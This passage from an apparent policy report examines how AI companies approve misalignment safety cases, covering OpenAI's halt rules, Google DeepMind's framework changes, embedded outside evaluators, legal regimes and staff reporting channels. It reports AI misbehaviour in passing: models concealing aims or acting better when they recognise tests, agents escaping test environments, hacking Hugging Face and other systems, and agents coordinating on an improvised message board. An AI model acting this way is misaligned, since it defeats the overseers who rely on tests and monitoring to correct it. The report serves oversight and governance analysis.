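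OpenAI can argue that it followed the rule, because it halted some of its training and the framework doesn't say where it has to specify the missing safeguards. Some of the safeguards were substantial. According to Constantin, new monitoring had covered all of Astra's work with tools since 7 August. The monitoring checks every token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

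But the company had said it would halt until it had a standard, and in September it had only a set of safeguards for one model. The people who judged them sufficient knew how Astra had performed and had a launch date in mind. Nobody outside that group had agreed beforehand on what requirements a Critical model should have to meet. It is hard to say which published rule weaker safeguards would have broken.

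The same gap exists for self-improvement, the area where a misalignment case matters most. A model is Critical in this area if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that speed for several months. If a model qualifies only under the second condition, OpenAI could use it for months before the halt applied.

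If OpenAI follows the Astra precedent, it will pause some training, have staff devise safeguards for the current model, and resume once its leaders are satisfied, perhaps within weeks. This is riskier for misalignment than for hacking. OpenAI can hire people to attack its defences against hackers, and if they get in, the failure is obvious. But if a model is hiding its aims, a weak standard and a strong one may produce the same reassuring results. A model at this level, or its predecessor, would probably also have done some of the research behind the new standard.

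OpenAI may already have made a decision of this kind. Its framework calls for a misalignment safeguards report on models rated High or Critical in any of the three areas. Astra would have needed one, and OpenAI's leaders presumably had to judge it without a written Critical standard.

The easiest way to end the halt on Larch, the hypothetical model that staff have rated Critical for self-improvement, is therefore to write the missing standard. Larch's team could write both the standard and the safety case in a weekend, and the case would very likely pass. A head of safety with a veto could still refuse, but the refusal would rest on that person's own view of what is safe, while everyone else could point to a standard that Larch had met.

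### Google's unannounced update

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024 and has updated it three times. There is no public account of who approved version 3.0 in September 2025 or version 3.1 in April 2026. The framework doesn't name anyone who has to agree to a change or approve a safety case. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that version 3.1 was the only update published without a press release.

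Approval at Google now depends on how risky an internal use is rather than on its scale, so a large rollout that Google considers low-risk may no longer need a review. The new threshold for stealth and situational awareness is defined so loosely that Google could change what it means in practice without changing the text.

Google's updates have also made the framework stricter in places, for example by requiring better security against insiders. There is no sign that Google rewrote a rule so that a particular model would pass. If it had, outsiders would have to detect it by comparing two versions of the framework with the dates of Google's model launches.

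### When a rule should be able to change

Early standards are often wrong, and the companies' own records contain examples. After a year with its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving them. It also had no reliable way to measure a safety margin that the policy required, and it concluded that testing every three months had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. If nobody could change the frameworks, Anthropic would have had to keep a bad testing schedule, and OpenAI would not have been required to add the monitoring it needed.

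Rigid rules can also reduce safety cases to a formality, because company staff who think a requirement is pointless tend to satisfy its wording and move on.

On the other hand, a rule matters most when it is inconvenient, which is also when the company has the strongest incentive to conclude that the rule was badly drafted. That conclusion may be correct. But by then the people proposing the change have seen the model's results and have a launch planned. They can't easily tell how much this is affecting their judgement, and outsiders are even less able to tell.

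The arguments for flexibility mostly support changing rules between models and tightening them at any time. They are much weaker for loosening a rule while a model is waiting for approval. A company could apply stricter rules immediately but looser ones only to models that start training later. This would sometimes delay a safe model because of a bad rule, which is a real drawback but a fairly small one compared with approving a dangerous model under a rule written to let it through.

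People would disagree about which changes loosen the rules. Anthropic described its July amendment as settling a difficult definition, but a critic could say it raised the threshold for acknowledging danger. In such cases, the company could assess the model awaiting a decision under both wordings and publish both results. This would show whether the amendment changed the result for that model, and if it did, the directors should know before they vote.

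OpenAI was right to make a halt the default where there is no standard yet. But the leaders who want the halt to end can also write the standard that ends it. OpenAI could fix this by requiring the SSC to approve any Critical standard before development resumes. It could also write the standard for self-improvement now, while no particular launch depends on it.

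## Outside evaluators, laws and staff who report problems

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do not need agreement from an outside evaluator, or from any regulator in California or the European Union, before they start using a model they consider safe enough. The EU can, however, restrict a model after its release. If a company approves a bad misalignment safety case, outsiders mostly have to find the mistake and then persuade somebody with more power to correct it.

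During 2026 the companies gave outside evaluators much more access to the evidence behind safety cases and somewhat more freedom to publish the problems they find. The companies did not give evaluators a veto, which would let them stop a model.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. But Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

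Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it for money. They still depend on its goodwill, because Anthropic set up the arrangement voluntarily and could presumably end it.

The review terms are still much better than the earlier ones. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal version of the August report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed it, the public might never have heard of it.

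METR published the first big result of its new access on 5 November, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Readers could not check much of METR's assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose this and to share its main conclusions about risk. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions more of a problem, because outsiders have only METR's interpretation.

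Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious concern, because faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. But the company also refused to show the redacted material to a committee of British MPs, even though MPs don't build models. In a letter of 4 December to the committee's chair, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

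### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman called employee-like access "a great idea" in September, but OpenAI set up a narrower arrangement two months later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists four organisations, each with its own subject.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
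| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the model | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks, with access to a handful of models |

Apollo Research's questions come closest to those a misalignment safety case has to answer. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could tell.

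According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company a say over the kind of evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

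*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in more detail. Under these terms, Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning, transcripts from training and the documents behind safety cases. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

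Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. If it found that an internal model was cheating on its alignment tests while helping to train a successor, it could not tell the public, even though that work may be the riskiest use of the model.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This partly makes up for the committee's lack of technical staff, since its members will see evidence that OpenAI's employees did not select for them. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the dispute with its contact at the company, then with executives and the committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee.

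OpenAI may also get time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles from September that give AI companies this time. The delay is sensible for a security hole that hackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a weak argument in a safety case, because publishing the weakness doesn't help anyone attack the model, and the company may be using the model in the meantime.

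OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could matter in Goodfire's case. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but Mowshowitz thinks the company's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

Critics complained most about assessors' access to people. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This gap matters because some staff noticed agents using an improvised message board in May,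 but what they knew never reached the right leaders. An assessor reading those messages might have noticed. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

### What Google DeepMind offers

Google DeepMind has not announced a similar arrangement. The best public evidence of outside access is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Google and three other companies let METR test internal models. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission.

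METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than individual models, and to be repeated regularly whether or not a company was about to release a model, though Google took part voluntarily. Regular assessment suits misalignment well because a safety case approved in March can become wrong by May if research teams have given the same model more access.

### What METR's reviews changed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments about misalignment since the pilot sabotage report in 2025. For its review of that report, METR received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

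In its next sabotage review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 but doubted the alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal bad behaviour. METR thought that Opus 4.6 might have behaved better because it recognised the tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate the model's awareness of tests and whether the model was hiding misaligned reasoning.

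Anthropic revised the report in response to the criticism. METR received the original on 11 February and a new version on 3 March, reviewed both, and told readers to rely on its review of the original. That was a good choice, because publishing only the second review would have made Anthropic look more careful than it was when it made its decision. METR also assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified, which other readers of the report could not do.

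METR criticised the February report's section on automated research and again expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In May, METR published an updated review alongside the original.

These reviews improved the documents more than the decisions. Opus 4.6 was already public when it was reviewed, so even a damning review could not have delayed the launch. The same was true in November, when METR assessed models from 15 July. Anthropic could get much more from its evaluators by giving them a draft before approval and requiring a written answer to their objections.

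### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind had much less contact with the reviewers of its safety case on scheming, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, and they describe the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026).

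The argument is that a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people monitor it. Tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both claims are right, the model is safe in this respect whatever its aims.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for testing safety cases. They read the case separately, checked each step for doubts that could defeat it, worked out their own routes to disaster, and built arguments for the opposite conclusion. They praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and for being unusually explicit about its structure, but they found several serious problems:

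- The case does not define "severe harm". The reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.
- It does not explain what "internal deployment" covers. That could be a few research teams or a company of about 185,000 people whose products include Android, Gmail and Search.
- It has no clear expiry condition, even though developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities that would make it invalid.
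- It assumes that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and supports this with little more than an analogy to human employees.

Most importantly, the reviewers doubted that severe harm requires great stealth. Their best counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update got through the normal checks and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone having to hide anything for long. If a misaligned model could do the same on purpose, a test showing that it is bad at sustained deception would not prove that it is safe.

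They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty code update. That example is weaker because the loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, whereas a saboteur would have to get the bad change past a reviewer who might be looking for sabotage. But the objection still holds, because that takes much less skill than hiding from everyone for months.

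Google DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. No later public response is known. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case when deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether it was only research. The difference matters because a flaw in a case that is only research doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the release.

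### Do the companies' claims allow a real check?

A misalignment case can also be too vague for reviewers to dispute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then judge both the company and the evaluator, and companies would find it harder to get away with choosing friendly reviewers.

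In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), evaluators instead start from a company's claims and try to verify or falsify them. OpenAI takes the same approach in its September principles and asks companies to state each claim's assumptions and limits. The two approaches are fairly compatible, because an evaluator who finds an unexpected behaviour can use it as evidence against a claim. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. None of the published terms requires a company to stop when an evaluator objects.

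### What California and the European Union require

Outside evaluators get access to the companies mostly by invitation. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has more force. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. If a developer breaks its framework or misleads the public about complying with it, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of Anthropic's expected valuation before its share sale, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably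 matter more than the money.

SB 53 has a loophole because a company can rewrite its framework, then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic and OpenAI also have separate documents for legal compliance, so the law may not bind them to everything in their better-known safety policies.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

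| Question | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company say who is responsible? | It must describe its internal governance, but need not name an approver | It must assign responsibility for severe risks across its management |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes, as a signatory |
| Must it report the risks of internal use? | It must send summaries to the state, normally every three months | The main duties concern models on the EU market |
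| Does it protect staff who report risks? | Yes, if their job involves managing serious safety risks | Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who inform the authorities |

Signatories also give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission may therefore know who approves safety cases at Google, even though the public doesn't.

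Neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to approve a misalignment safety case in advance. The European Commission comes closer to having a veto than California does, because since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, demand safety measures and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If officials found a safety case unconvincing, they could try to use these powers, but the model would usually be on sale already. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and a company could argue that this covers the internal use that worries misalignment researchers most.

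The Commission may soon have to decide how far that exemption reaches. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

Company leaders have also asked for stronger laws. Altman has argued for a federal framework built on safety cases, according to Constantin. Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. His proposal would create the missing outside veto and apply it before staff could use the model. But Congress would have to pass it, and officials would need enough expertise to reject a company's argument for good reasons, or they might approve whatever the company sent them.

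### Staff who report problems

Employees often know about a bad approval before outsiders do. At Anthropic, staff report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board receives regular updates on these reports.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework directs employees to the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which also covers other complaints. Google's safety framework mentions only unspecified "escalation procedures", so a worried researcher would probably use the company's general compliance channels. SB 53 now requires all large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports of catastrophic risk, and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

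A reporting channel is of little use if staff are afraid to use it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, two days after it signed the White House accord, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. OpenAI said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", which they deny. Tomek Korbak had been the contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Mikita Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

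Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI is entitled to protect secrets, and an embedded evaluator does not need access to every employee's inbox. But the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, and SB 53 would not clearly protect those who do, because it covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem, but does not list evaluators.

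### When the complaint is about the RSO

Anthropic has a more awkward problem, because its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) both handles reports of violations and approves Risk Reports. Version 2.2 of its policy promised a way to take complaints about the RSO's conduct to one or more directors. This is the right idea, but it may be too narrow. An employee who thinks the company approved a weak misalignment case may think only that the RSO was wrong, not that the RSO committed misconduct. Under a strict reading, that complaint would still go to the RSO.

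SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies to share these reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. But the law does not require an independent investigation, and an honest mistake may not count as wrongdoing. Anthropic could fix this by sending every complaint about an approval to a director who was not involved in the approval, with a copy to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could then use its right to request an outside review.

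Suppose thousands of copies of Larch, the hypothetical model, start work at Anthropic on Monday. The reviewer who objected to Larch believes that the RSO ignored the objection, and files an anonymous report. Only a handful of people knew about the objection, so the RSO can easily guess who wrote the report. The reviewer could instead go to California's attorney general, and would have legal protection if they had reasonable cause to believe that Larch poses a specific and substantial danger. But the attorney general would need evidence that Anthropic had broken its framework or misled the public, and the company may have done neither.

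METR's staff are down the corridor and could examine the transcripts themselves. If they agreed with the reviewer, they could publish that conclusion, though perhaps not the evidence for it. Anthropic would still decide whether to stop Larch.
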